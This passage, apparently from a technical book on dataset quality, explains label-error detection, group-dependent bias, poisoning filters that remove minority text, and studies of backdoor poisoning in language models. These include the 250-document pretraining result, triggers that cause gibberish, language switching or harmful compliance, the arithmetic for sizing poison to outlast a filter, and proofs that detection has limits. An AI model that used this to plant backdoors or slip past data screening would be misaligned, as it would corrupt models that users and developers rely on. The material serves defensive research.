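A reference population cannot reveal the contractors' mistake about polite complaints, because the number of reviews from each group may be exactly right. Confident learning looks for such mistakes by comparing the given labels with a model's predictions. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the method, which works with any classifier that outputs probabilities:

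1. Split the data into four parts. Train a model on three of them and predict the labels of the fourth, then rotate until every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each label, average the probability that the model gives to that label over all the examples that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. If an example's predicted probability for some label reaches that label's threshold, treat that label as its probable true one. If several labels qualify, choose the one with the highest probability.
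4. Count the examples for each pair of given label and probable true label. Those where the two differ are the suspected errors.
5. Remove them or have a person check them, and train the final model on the result.

With n_j for the number of examples labelled j, the threshold is

t_j = (1/n_j) × sum of the predicted probabilities of j over the examples labelled j

Suppose Harbour's thresholds are 0.9 for positive and 0.7 for negative. The method flags a review labelled negative as a suspected error if the model gives it a 93% probability of being positive. It does not flag the review at 85%, even though positive is still the more likely label according to the model. Separate thresholds help when a model tends to be more confident about one label than another, as often happens when that label is much more common.

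A suspected label error is not always a mistake. In ImageNet, confident learning estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled "projectile", which is also true of a missile, so the fault lies in the overlapping categories. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10 the errors found by confident learning did not match those that people recognised, so a developer should be wary of automatically deleting the examples it flags.

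The method's main assumption is a bigger problem for finding bias. Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Leopards may often be labelled as jaguars, for example, but the chance must be the same for every leopard picture. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) distinguishes this from group-dependent label noise, in which the chance also depends on a sensitive attribute such as race. Researchers link group-dependent noise to discrimination.

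Harbour's polite complaints show what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose there are 1,000 of them and the model can recognise their style, so that its predictions follow the labels they usually carry:

| Complaints wrongly labelled positive | Model's prediction | What confident learning flags |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% negative | The 200 wrong labels |
| 950 | 95% positive | The 50 correct labels |
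| 1,000 | Nearly 100% positive | Nothing |

In the middle row, cleaning the data would remove the last evidence of what the guests meant. If the provenance record identifies the annotators, Harbour could ask people from the guests' own countries to label a sample of the same reviews and compare the two sets of labels.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, found a similar weakening in an experiment. In segmentation, the label is an outline drawn around part of an image. In 30,000 face photographs, they shrank the outlines for a chosen share of the women and left the men's unchanged. They used confident learning to estimate how much of each outlined area was mislabelled. The estimate stayed between 2.7% and 3.3% for men, but for women it rose from 3.1% with no added bias to 9.3% when a quarter of their outlines were shrunk and 15.0%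 when half were.

The method also estimates whether outlines are too large or too small. This signal was strongest, at −6.1%, when half the women's outlines were too small. It weakened to −2.9% when all of them were, because the model had learned the bias as though it were correct. Parikh and colleagues therefore recommend the method for moderate bias, which they consider the most common case.

Their results also show why a developer should not judge fairness by biased labels. They measured the gap between men and women in how well the model's outlines matched the labelled ones. When the share of shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap narrowed from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the biased labels, but widened from 5.5 to 17.0 when measured against the original outlines.

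On real skin photographs with no added bias, the estimated error was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin. The gap could reflect careless outlines, but the darker images may also be harder to outline, and the method cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, found that forcing a model to treat groups equally can make it both less accurate and less fair if the method ignores differences in the groups' label error rates. Parikh and colleagues instead teach the model each group's style of labelling and then apply the better style to everyone. When all the women's outlines were shrunk, this reduced the true gap from 21.0 to 8.9 points, but the method requires knowing which group has the better labels.

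### Searching for subgroups where a model fails

A model can learn a false association from a dataset even when its groups are balanced and its labels are correct. ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, was designed to contain such an association. In the version used in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), 75% of even digits are red and 75% of odd digits are blue. The two colours are about equally common and every label is correct. A model that looks only at colour can tell odd from even 75% of the time, but it will get every red 3 and blue 4 wrong.

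A search for such failures can run as follows:

1. Test the model on examples with reliable labels.
2. Divide the results by provenance fields and other attributes, including combinations such as colour and digit.
3. Compare each subgroup's error rate with the overall rate.
4. For a subgroup that does badly, change only the suspected feature, such as the colour, and see whether the prediction changes.

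A small subgroup can have a high error rate by chance. If the overall error rate is 10%, the standard error for a subgroup of 100 examples is 3 percentage points, so a rate of 20% is strong evidence of a problem if the developer tests only that subgroup. A developer who tests 200 such subgroups should expect about five to exceed 16% by chance, and should confirm any finding on new data. If no field identifies the affected group, the developer can cluster the model's mistakes by their representations and read a sample from each cluster, though this may miss groups that the model does not represent separately.

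Dodge and colleagues tested a model pretrained on C4 for associations with ethnicity by asking it 294,000 questions. Each offered a choice between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver, with nothing in the question to justify either answer. The model's answers were among the most favourable for Jewish people and among the least favourable for Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab".

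The website field then helped to locate the difference. The gap was 7.5 points across C4 and 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles, and there was no gap in Al Jazeera articles. A developer could therefore change the association by changing the mix of websites, although correcting many associations at once this way would be difficult. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove that these word counts caused the model's answers.

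### Which kinds of bias do the most harm

To compare kinds of bias, Ceccon and colleagues added them deliberately to seven datasets. They measured the gap between groups in the true positive rate, the share of genuinely positive cases that a model recognises. They also measured the strength of proxies, which are features that reveal a person's group without naming it, as a first name can reveal gender. Their measure is the AUC of a second model that tries to guess the group from the other features, where 0.5 is no better than chance. These are four of the results:

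| Dataset and groups | Original gap | Gap with the group removed from training | Gap with 20% of the group's positive labels reversed | Gap with all of them reversed | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| NIH chest images, by gender | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.998 |
| Compas, by race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Folktables, by race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

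Reversing a fifth of women's positive labels in the Adult dataset did about as much harm as leaving women out. Skewed labels widened the gap between groups most where proxies for group membership were strong, because the model could use them to distinguish the group whose labels were skewed. Where proxies were weak, as in Folktables, the model missed more positive cases in both groups. Skewed labels can therefore harm both groups even when the gap between them is small.

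Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasise under-representation. That may be right for tables of income or employment, where both groups often follow much the same pattern. But their conclusion would be a poor guide for language models, which can hardly learn a language that is missing from their data. Their "unbiased" test data was also a random sample of each original dataset, so the gap would not show any bias already in Compas, a dataset on reoffending.

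A proposed Data Bias Profile would record the results of bias checks. It would contain the difference in group shares, the strength of proxies, and a measure of label bias based on how well a model separates positive from negative examples in each group. The profile would be useful in a provenance record because the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias but does not specify a test.

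### When a poisoning filter removes a minority

The search for poison can undo the work of collecting balanced data. Take 9,500 examples from a majority group whose values have a mean of 0, and 500 from a minority group with a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. None is poisoned. A filter that drops everything above 2.5 has this effect:

| | Before | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
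| Majority | 9,500 | 59 | 9,441 |
| Minority | 500 | 346 | 154 |
| Minority's share | 5% | | 1.6% |

The filter discards 69% of the minority examples but only 4% of the data overall, so a summary that gives only the overall figure could make it look harmless. Raising the threshold to 4 would remove about 79 minority examples and keep their share at 4.2%, but any poison between 2.5 and 4 would then pass.

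If the provenance record identifies the groups, the developer can instead drop values more than 2.5 above each group's own mean. This removes about 59 majority examples and three minority ones, so the minority's share stays at 5%. But this fairer filter depends more on trustworthy records, because an attacker who can falsify the group field can mark poisoned examples as minority data and give them any value up to 5.5.

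A small change to a filter's threshold can have a large effect on a minority group. *Sliced-Wasserstein Distance-based Data Selection* (2025) tested a filter on a toy dataset containing a majority group, a minority group and obvious outliers. At a threshold of 0.1, the filter removed only the outliers, but at 0.05 it also removed the minority group.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* reports a similar effect on ColoredMNIST, using a filter designed to protect privacy. The filter removed minority examples, such as red odd digits, more often than majority ones, and the model's performance fell more on the minority. In a test of how much the trained model revealed about an example planted in each group, the minority example scored 1.145 and the majority example 0.043. A model tends to memorise rare examples because it can learn little about them from the rest of the data.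 Any filter that looks for memorised examples, whether to protect privacy or to find poisoned data, is therefore likely to remove a larger share of a minority's data.

C4 contains a well-documented case from real web text. Its creators removed every document containing a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on geolocated tweets to estimate the dialect of each document, and compared how many the word list removed:

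| Estimated dialect | Documents removed | Share of the final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |

Only about 31% of the removed documents were in clusters of largely sexual content. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation.

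The dialect model cannot identify authors, so it would probably count a formal article by an African American writer as White-aligned English. The word list also explains only part of the imbalance, because African American English was already scarce before this filter, at about 0.11% of documents when calculated from the removal rates. Dropping the word list would restore the documents it removed, but a developer who wanted a representative share would also have to collect more text in African American English.

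### Bias planted on purpose

An attacker can also aim to make a model unfair. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes an attack that calculates which poisoned examples would most widen the disparity between groups. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's model, because poison designed against a substitute also worked on the real target. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) also treats fairness as a target alongside accuracy. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) proved that a simple strategy can make a naive Bayes classifier, which learns from how often each feature occurs with each label, as unfair as possible. In its experiments on several kinds of model, a small amount of poison increased unfairness much more than earlier attacks did, while accuracy was about the same or slightly lower.

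Defences that monitor overall accuracy are poorly suited to detecting these attacks. Suppose foreign guests wrote 5% of the reviews that Harbour's model has to classify, and poison raises the error rate on their reviews from 10% to 50%. The overall error rate would rise by only two points. A trusted set of 280 reviews with the same proportions would include about 14 by foreign guests, and the attack would cause about six more mistakes. Testing data by source, as described earlier, could easily miss the effect of any one account. Measuring accuracy separately for foreign guests would help, but Harbour would need more than 14 of their reviews and would first have to suspect that the attack affected that group.

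Attackers can also target groups that are not protected by law. Jagielski and colleagues studied attacks on subpopulations, meaning any set of similar examples an attacker chooses, and found clear limits to the existing defences. These attacks make the model perform worse on ordinary inputs from the chosen group, so defenders have no trigger to look for.

Such an attack is easier when a group has few examples. If Harbour has only 40 reviews by families staying in hostels, an attacker can outnumber them by adding 60 with false labels, about 0.12% of the dataset. A filter that compares neighbouring examples may then treat the genuine labels as errors. Collecting more examples from small groups therefore helps defend against poisoning as well as reduce bias.

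### Telling planted bias from inherited bias

None of the detectors described so far can show whether someone planted a bias. Contractor a07 might have reversed the labels on 100 reviews of a hotel chain to damage it. A contractor whose unpleasant stay there affected how they read every review could sincerely assign the same 100 labels. A detector that uses only the reviews and labels would give both cases identical scores.

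Provenance records can supply circumstantial evidence about whether a skew was planted. If the same skew appears in Harbour Reviews 1.0, the new contractors did not start it, although someone may have planted it in that older dataset. If all twelve contractors misread polite complaints, a shared background or unclear instructions would be more likely than a conspiracy. A skew that began suddenly, came from a few new accounts and affected only one company would be more suspicious. Each of these patterns can mislead. For example, one careless person can also produce a concentrated skew.

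The record is most useful when it shows a processing step that caused the skew. C4's word list and the documents it removed are public, so Dodge and colleagues could measure the list's effect on each dialect, and nobody has to suspect an outside attacker. For a07's labels, the record may never show the motive. Harbour can correct the 100 labels without knowing the motive, but as long as sabotage remains possible, it also has to recheck the other 3,900.

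## Screening text for language models

A language model developer cannot check a hundred million documents by hand, the way Harbour can recheck 3,900 labels. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 review on health systems, calls expert screening of whole training sets impractical and prohibitively expensive. Software therefore has to screen nearly all the text. Many of the detectors described above need labels, which pretraining text lacks, so a filter can use only the text itself and any information in the provenance record.

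### Word frequency

A word-frequency filter compares the suspect text with a reference collection that the developer has some reason to trust. People who plant backdoors often choose a rare word as the trigger, so that ordinary users do not set it off by accident. If every poisoned document contains that word, it becomes much more common in the suspect text than in the reference. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, base their filter on the ratio

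r(w) = count of w in the suspect text / max(1, count of w in the reference)

The 1 prevents division by zero when the word is absent from the reference. Suppose Harbour compares two equal-sized batches of reviews. "Breakfast" occurs 9,000 times in the new batch and 8,800 times in the old one, a ratio of 1.02. An invented word that occurs 250 times in the new batch and never in the old one has a ratio of 250. Harbour can choose the threshold by running the filter on ordinary text. Draganov and colleagues set theirs to flag 5% of a public dataset of prompts and answers.

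Flagging new words takes little computation, but they have many innocent causes, such as a hotel opening or a newly named storm. An attacker can also build the trigger from common words that rarely occur together. The filter could count phrases instead, but web text contains so many different phrases that a large share of those in any batch will be new.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text and assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

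perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of log p(token | earlier tokens) )

If a language model gave every token in a document a probability of 1/20, the document's perplexity would be 20. Fluent prose has low perplexity and random strings have very high perplexity, so a filter can flag every document above a threshold.

Perplexity is averaged over all the tokens in a document, so it can hide a short trigger. Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens, of which 997 have a probability of 1/20 and the three in the trigger have a probability of one in a million each. The perplexity rises only from 20 to about 20.7. A finer filter looks for individual surprising words, for example by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the perplexity falls. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that searching for surprising tokens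 can cause false positives, because real data is full of anomalies. Part numbers, chemical names and misspelt forum posts would all look suspicious. A scoring model trained mostly on standard English would probably also assign lower probabilities to other dialects, so a strict threshold could repeat the damage done by C4's word list.

Fluent poison has the opposite advantage. A perplexity filter would have little reason to flag the slanted reader comments that Graf and colleagues planted.

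### Embedding outliers

An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A filter can flag texts whose lists are far from the rest, or apply the spectral and clustering methods described earlier. Draganov and colleagues used a general-purpose embedding model for this.

An embedding model that has never trained on the poisoned data has not learned to respond strongly to the trigger. It gives a long review with one odd word almost the same embedding, or list of numbers, as the review without that word. Embeddings are more useful for finding a batch of near-copies or many documents on one unusual subject.

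### A language model as judge

The developer can also ask another language model to judge whether each example looks suspicious. In the basic version that Draganov and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini first read 1,000 examples and listed suspicious themes. It then removed the examples in the dataset that matched those themes. In a stronger "oracle" version, the researchers gave the judge a full description of the attack, which a real developer would not have.

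The first step of the basic version suits a small, heavily poisoned dataset. If 250 documents in 100 million were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 0.25% chance of containing any of them, so it would probably not reveal which theme the judge should look for.

The computation needed for screening depends on the judge's size. As a rule of thumb, a model uses about a third as much computation to read a token as a model of the same size uses to train on it. A judge with 4 billion parameters that read all the training text of a 13-billion-parameter model would therefore add about 10% to the computation needed for training. A perplexity filter with 1 billion parameters would add less than 3%. For a fine-tuning dataset of a few thousand examples, either model would need only a trivial amount of computation.

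### Tests with and without an obvious marker

Draganov and colleagues first checked that their filters worked on known attacks. These are the results, with recall followed by the false positive rate:

| Test data | Version | Word frequency | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor examples with a nonsense word inserted | Basic | 100%, 0% | 100%, 6.0% |
| Clean data | Basic | No poison, 3.6% | No poison, 7.8% |
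| Examples that together give the model a dictator's persona | Oracle | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0.07% |
| Answers about food that carry a hidden association | Oracle | 0%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| Answers that secretly encode information | Oracle | Not reported | 100%, 0% |

In the first test, both filters caught every example that carried the marker, which was an easy target because all the poisoned examples contained the same meaningless word. The judge had a 6% false positive rate, but Draganov and colleagues say that these examples, though they lacked the marker, contained other kinds of bad behaviour. A developer might have wanted to remove them anyway.

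The food dataset contained no conspicuous words, and the word-frequency filter missed all of it even though the researchers had set the filter up as favourably as possible. The judge did well on the last three rows, but it had a description of what to look for and, for the encoded answers, the code book. These results show that a judge can recognise a hidden pattern that someone has described to it, which is easier than discovering one.

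Draganov and colleagues designed a covert poison to leave no such marker, and both filters flagged less than 6% of it, even in their oracle versions. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) found that the best-scoring filter caught 38.8% of the poisoned examples in crowdsourced fine-tuning data, while a language-model judge caught only 4.1%.

### How 250 documents were enough at every size

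A missed document matters more when an attack needs fewer of them. Earlier research on pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Since larger models train on more text, an attack that needed a fixed share would become harder as models grew.

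Souly and colleagues, a group from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch:

1. They chose four model sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.
2. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.
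3. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset.
4. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds.

Each poisoned document contained real text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens. These documents were meant to train a model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers gave each model 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. Perplexity was used here only to measure the attack's effect on the model's output, not to filter the data.

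With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every size. With 100, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which made up a smaller share of the larger datasets:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
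| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

In Anthropic's published charts, the smallest model responded latest and least to 250 poisoned documents. With 500, the curves for all four model sizes largely overlapped. If clean data diluted the poison, the largest model should have been the least affected.

Of the three doses tested, 250 poisoned documents was the smallest that worked, and the real minimum may be lower. In the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the gibberish began after they had trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

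Souly and colleagues then tested a different backdoor behaviour, switching languages, on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from a halfway point and added documents that switched from English to German after a trigger. These poisoned documents made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, but the attack's success again depended mainly on how many of them the model had been trained on. Packing many into the same minibatch made each one less effective. One of the poisoned models scored within a percentage point of the original on seven standard tests of ability, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

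Fine-tuning followed much the same pattern. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed to make the model follow harmful requests after a trigger. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at all three dataset sizes. A formula fitted to these runs implies that a hundredfold increase in clean data adds only about five to the number required. The fit is loose, as the formula predicts 32 to 37 poisoned examples, fewer than the 50 to 90 measured.

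### Limits of the result

The pretraining result covers simple, low-stakes backdoors. Models easily learn to produce gibberish, and the researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass a model's safety training. The fine-tuning experiments did plant a backdoor for harmful requests, but fine-tuning uses much smaller datasets and happens after pretraining.

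Thirteen billion parameters is also small by current standards. Llama 3.1 405B, which DFRLab tested for memorised propaganda, has about 30 times as many. The trend was flat across a twentyfold range of sizes, so a sudden change just above that range is unlikely, but nobody has shown that it continues in larger models. The trend also does not hold for every kind of poison. Draganov and colleagues found that the success of their covert attack depended on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples.

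A backdoor in a pretrained model must also survive later training. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at rates that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They then simulated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This reduced the attack success rate almost to zero in Pythia, and about 100 such examples reduced it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

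This test favoured the defender because the extra training targeted the behaviour that the backdoor produced. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted cannot be sure of doing that. Souly and colleagues say they have not tested realistic post-training, and the earlier studies they cite had mixed results. In one, backdoors that produced gibberish survived fine-tuning, while those for harmful requests mostly did not. In another, backdoors survived more often in larger models, but the researchers had not planted them during pretraining.

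### What a filter does to 100 million documents

Suppose that a collection of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and that a filter has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Such a filter would be better than most of those measured on hard cases. On average, the results would be:

- poisoned documents caught: 0.95 × 250 ≈ 238
- clean documents flagged: 0.01 × 99,999,750 ≈ 1,000,000
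- precision: 238 / 1,000,238 ≈ 0.02%

A reviewer would have to read about 4,200 flagged documents to find each poisoned one. At a minute per document, one person would need about eight working years to read every flagged document.

The filter's low precision matters less if the developer deletes everything it flags. Deleting 1% of a web collection is a small loss, considering that Dolma 3's ordinary filters rejected more than 90% of the pages with comments that reached them. The main danger, as described earlier, is that the million deleted documents could include most of a small group's text.

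If an attacker planted 250 poisoned documents, the filter would leave about 12. That would stop the attack if the threshold that Souly and colleagues found applies. Even a filter with 60% recall would leave 100, a number that failed in all their pretraining runs. A mediocre filter is therefore worth having against an attacker who plants 250 documents and does not account for the filter.

An attacker who expects the filter can plant more. If k poisoned documents must survive and a share (1 − recall) gets through, the number to plant is

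N = k / (1 − recall)

With k = 250 and 95% recall, N = 250 / 0.05 = 5,000. Other values of recall give:

| Recall | Documents needed for 250 to survive, on average |
|---|---|
| 6% | 266 |
| 60% | 625 |
| 95% | 5,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 |

Five thousand documents are still only 0.005% of the collection. But the attacker first has to get them into the collection, and Anthropic argues that attackers were always limited more by access to the data than by the number of documents. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker who posted comments on random pages would need about 190,000 attempts to place 250 poisoned documents. Adding this filter would multiply that by 20, to 3.8 million. For an attacker who already knew which pages accept comments, the number would rise from about 6,300 to 126,000.

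These figures assume, among other things, that 250 surviving documents are enough, a threshold that comes from one simple kind of attack. N is the number an attacker must plant for 250 to survive on average. An attacker who planted exactly 5,000 would have only about an even chance that at least 250 survived, and would need to plant about 5,650 to be 98% sure.

The more doubtful assumption is that the filter misses each poisoned document independently and that its recall stays the same as the attacker adds more. Recall could rise, because 5,000 documents with the same trigger are easier to detect than 250. The word-frequency ratio of an otherwise unused trigger, for example, would be 20 times as high. Recall could also collapse if the attacker finds a style of document that the filter always passes, and 250 documents in that style would again be enough.

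Combining filters has the same difficulty. Their mistakes are likely to coincide, since a fluent document made of common words has little that either a word-frequency filter or a perplexity filter can detect. If their mistakes were unrelated, two filters with 95% recall each would together miss only 0.25% of the poison, and the attacker would need 100,000 documents.

### False medical text, and a check on the answers

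Alber, Yang and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, studied data poisoning that needs no trigger and published their findings in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government digest of the study.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports that when 0.001% of the training data was misinformation, harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change. That share is about six times what 250 documents made up in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, and the effect was much weaker. But the effect did not depend on a trigger, so patients and doctors could have encountered it by accident.

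A well-written article that recommends the wrong drug is hard to filter before training because it has a normal vocabulary and low perplexity, and its embedding lies among those of other medical articles. A judge could catch the error only if it could identify the right drug. A provenance record would help if it let the developer restrict medical text to recognised publishers, but this would also exclude good material from elsewhere.

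Alber and colleagues therefore checked the model's answers instead of its training data. They used a biomedical knowledge graph, which is a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. A check of this kind has three steps:

1. Extract the medical claims from the model's answer.
2. Look for each claimed relationship in the graph.
3. Flag the answer if the graph does not support a claim.

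The review reports a recall of 91.9%, a precision of 81.3% and an F1 score of 85.7%. That recall and precision would give an F1 score of 86.3%, so one of the three figures is probably slightly off.

This method does not require the developer to find the poison, or even to know that there is any. It also catches errors the model learned from honest but outdated pages. However, it works only where somebody has compiled the facts in a form that software can search, and it will flag correct claims that are newer than the graph. It would do little against gibberish or a preference for one car maker. An attacker who could edit the graph could also make a false claim pass.

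Precision would be lower in ordinary use if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. If half the test answers were harmful, for example, a precision of 81.3% would imply a false positive rate of about 21%. In a hospital where only 1% of answers were harmful, precision would then fall to about 4%, and staff would soon ignore the warnings.

### What developers disclose

In its account of the 250-document study, Anthropic calls for defences that work at scale but does not describe how it screens the data for its own Claude models. The account therefore shows how an attack behaves in a controlled test, but not how likely the same poison would be to reach a commercial model.

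The account describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. This argument is reasonable for a developer that keeps improving its filters and reruns them on old data. It is weaker when attackers can test their documents on public filters first, which also gives developers a legitimate reason to keep some details secret.

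Some developers of open models and datasets, such as those behind TildeOpen LLM and Dolma 3, have described or released their filters. Outsiders cannot tell from this alone how much poison the filters catch, and Graf and colleagues had to run their own test for Dolma 3. The public summaries that the EU and California require do not solve this problem either, since a developer can describe its sources and say that it cleaned the data without reporting its filters' recall.

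A developer could measure recall by adding harmless test documents before the filters run and counting how many get through. It could publish the results for each type of attack, along with the share of clean text removed from each language or dialect, while keeping the filters' exact rules private. The recall figures would still cover only the types of attack the developer had thought to test.

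## What cannot be detected from the data alone

A filter's success against known attacks is only weak evidence that it will catch unknown ones. Theory suggests that no detector can work against every attack without making assumptions about the clean data or the attack. Some harmful training sets may contain nothing that a content filter could recognise, because the harm depends on which model generated the data and which model is trained on it.

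### A planted trigger or an ordinary feature

Suppose 250 of Harbour Data's reviews mention a rooftop sauna, and all 250 are positive. A hotel may have opened a sauna that its guests love, or an attacker may have written the reviews so that a model will classify any review with that phrase as positive, even a complaint. If the words and labels are identical in both cases, a detector that uses only words and labels must give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

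In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make this argument about images. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels, which were still correct, unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify pictures of other things as "cat" when they added a hat. Some triggers exist without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and CIFAR-10 models tend to classify pictures with added antlers as "deer".

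The argument runs as follows:

1. A trigger is a feature of some training examples that strongly affects the model's output.
2. Natural data also contains such features.
3. Statistical methods can separate planted examples from natural ones only if they start with some description of natural data, and nobody has an adequate one for photographs.
4. Every detector must therefore assume something about the clean data or the attack, and it can fail when that assumption is false.

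Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind four groups of defences:

| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples separate from clean ones in the model's representations | An adaptive attacker can prevent the separation |
| The trigger is small or has a particular form | A hat is neither |
| Poison does not help the model with clean examples | Some poisoned examples with correct labels do help |
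| Common features are enough to learn the task | Many useful features occur in only a few examples |

The argument is convincing for detectors that examine only the data. It does not apply to provenance records, which could show whether the 250 reviewers had booked rooms at a hotel with a sauna.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that is tied to the attack's success. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature, such as its confidence in their given label, after training on exactly k other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

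s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of examples, by some margin δ:

s_trigger(k) ≥ s_other(k) + δ

The output is low with no poisoned examples and high once a backdoor works, so it must rise steeply at some point as poisoned examples are added. If another feature were stronger, an attacker could use that feature as the trigger instead, and a defence would have no reason to flag the weaker one over it.

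To measure strength, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training image affected the models' output on every other image. They then searched for the group of images that reinforced one another most, removed the highest-scoring 10% of the dataset (20% in one case), and retrained. Across eight attacks, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In one of these tests, the spectral signatures defence left accuracy on triggered images at 31%.

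The assumption failed at first in one of the two experiments where 5% of the data was poisoned with false labels. Each model trained on half the dataset, which already contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The AUC for separating poisoned from clean images by strength was 0.61. Training on 30% of the dataset instead raised the AUC to 0.99, but a developer who did not know which images were poisoned would have had trouble choosing that setting.

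The method could also remove valuable data. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, which is a strong feature because one extra picture can greatly improve accuracy on that breed. An attacker might be able to use the breed as a trigger, but the developer would still want to keep the pictures.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. In their model, a coin toss decides whether a dataset of N examples is clean or whether each example has a probability γ of coming from the attacker. The detector has to say which, and an error rate of 1/2 is no better than guessing. They consider four detectors, each with more information than the one before:

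| Detector | Information available |
|---|---|
| Model check | The trained model and some clean examples |
| Data check | The training data and some clean examples |
| Data check with perfect knowledge of clean data | The training data and the exact distribution of clean examples |
| Data check with perfect knowledge of the attack | All of the above and the exact distribution of poisoned examples |

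Even the best-informed detector has a limit. Let P₀ be the distribution of clean examples and P_b that of poisoned ones. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The detector's error rate is at least

1/2 − (γN/2) × TV(P₀, P_b)

Here γN is the expected number of poisoned examples. If that number is 250 and the distance is 0.001, the error rate is at least 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

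The main theorem is about a detector that knows the clean distribution but not the attack. It assumes that poisoned and clean examples differ greatly, with a distance of at least 1 − β. Let |X| be the number of different examples that could possibly exist, and let L = ln(1/(2α)). To keep the error rate at or below α for every clean distribution and every such attack, the detector needs a dataset of size

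N ≥ −L/2 + √( L²/4 + (β|X| − 1)L )

For α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the minimum dataset size is about 10⁹⁴² images for MNIST and 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no dataset is large enough, and every detector has an attack that reduces it to guessing. The two detectors with less information cannot do better, so the result also rules out a universal check on the trained model.

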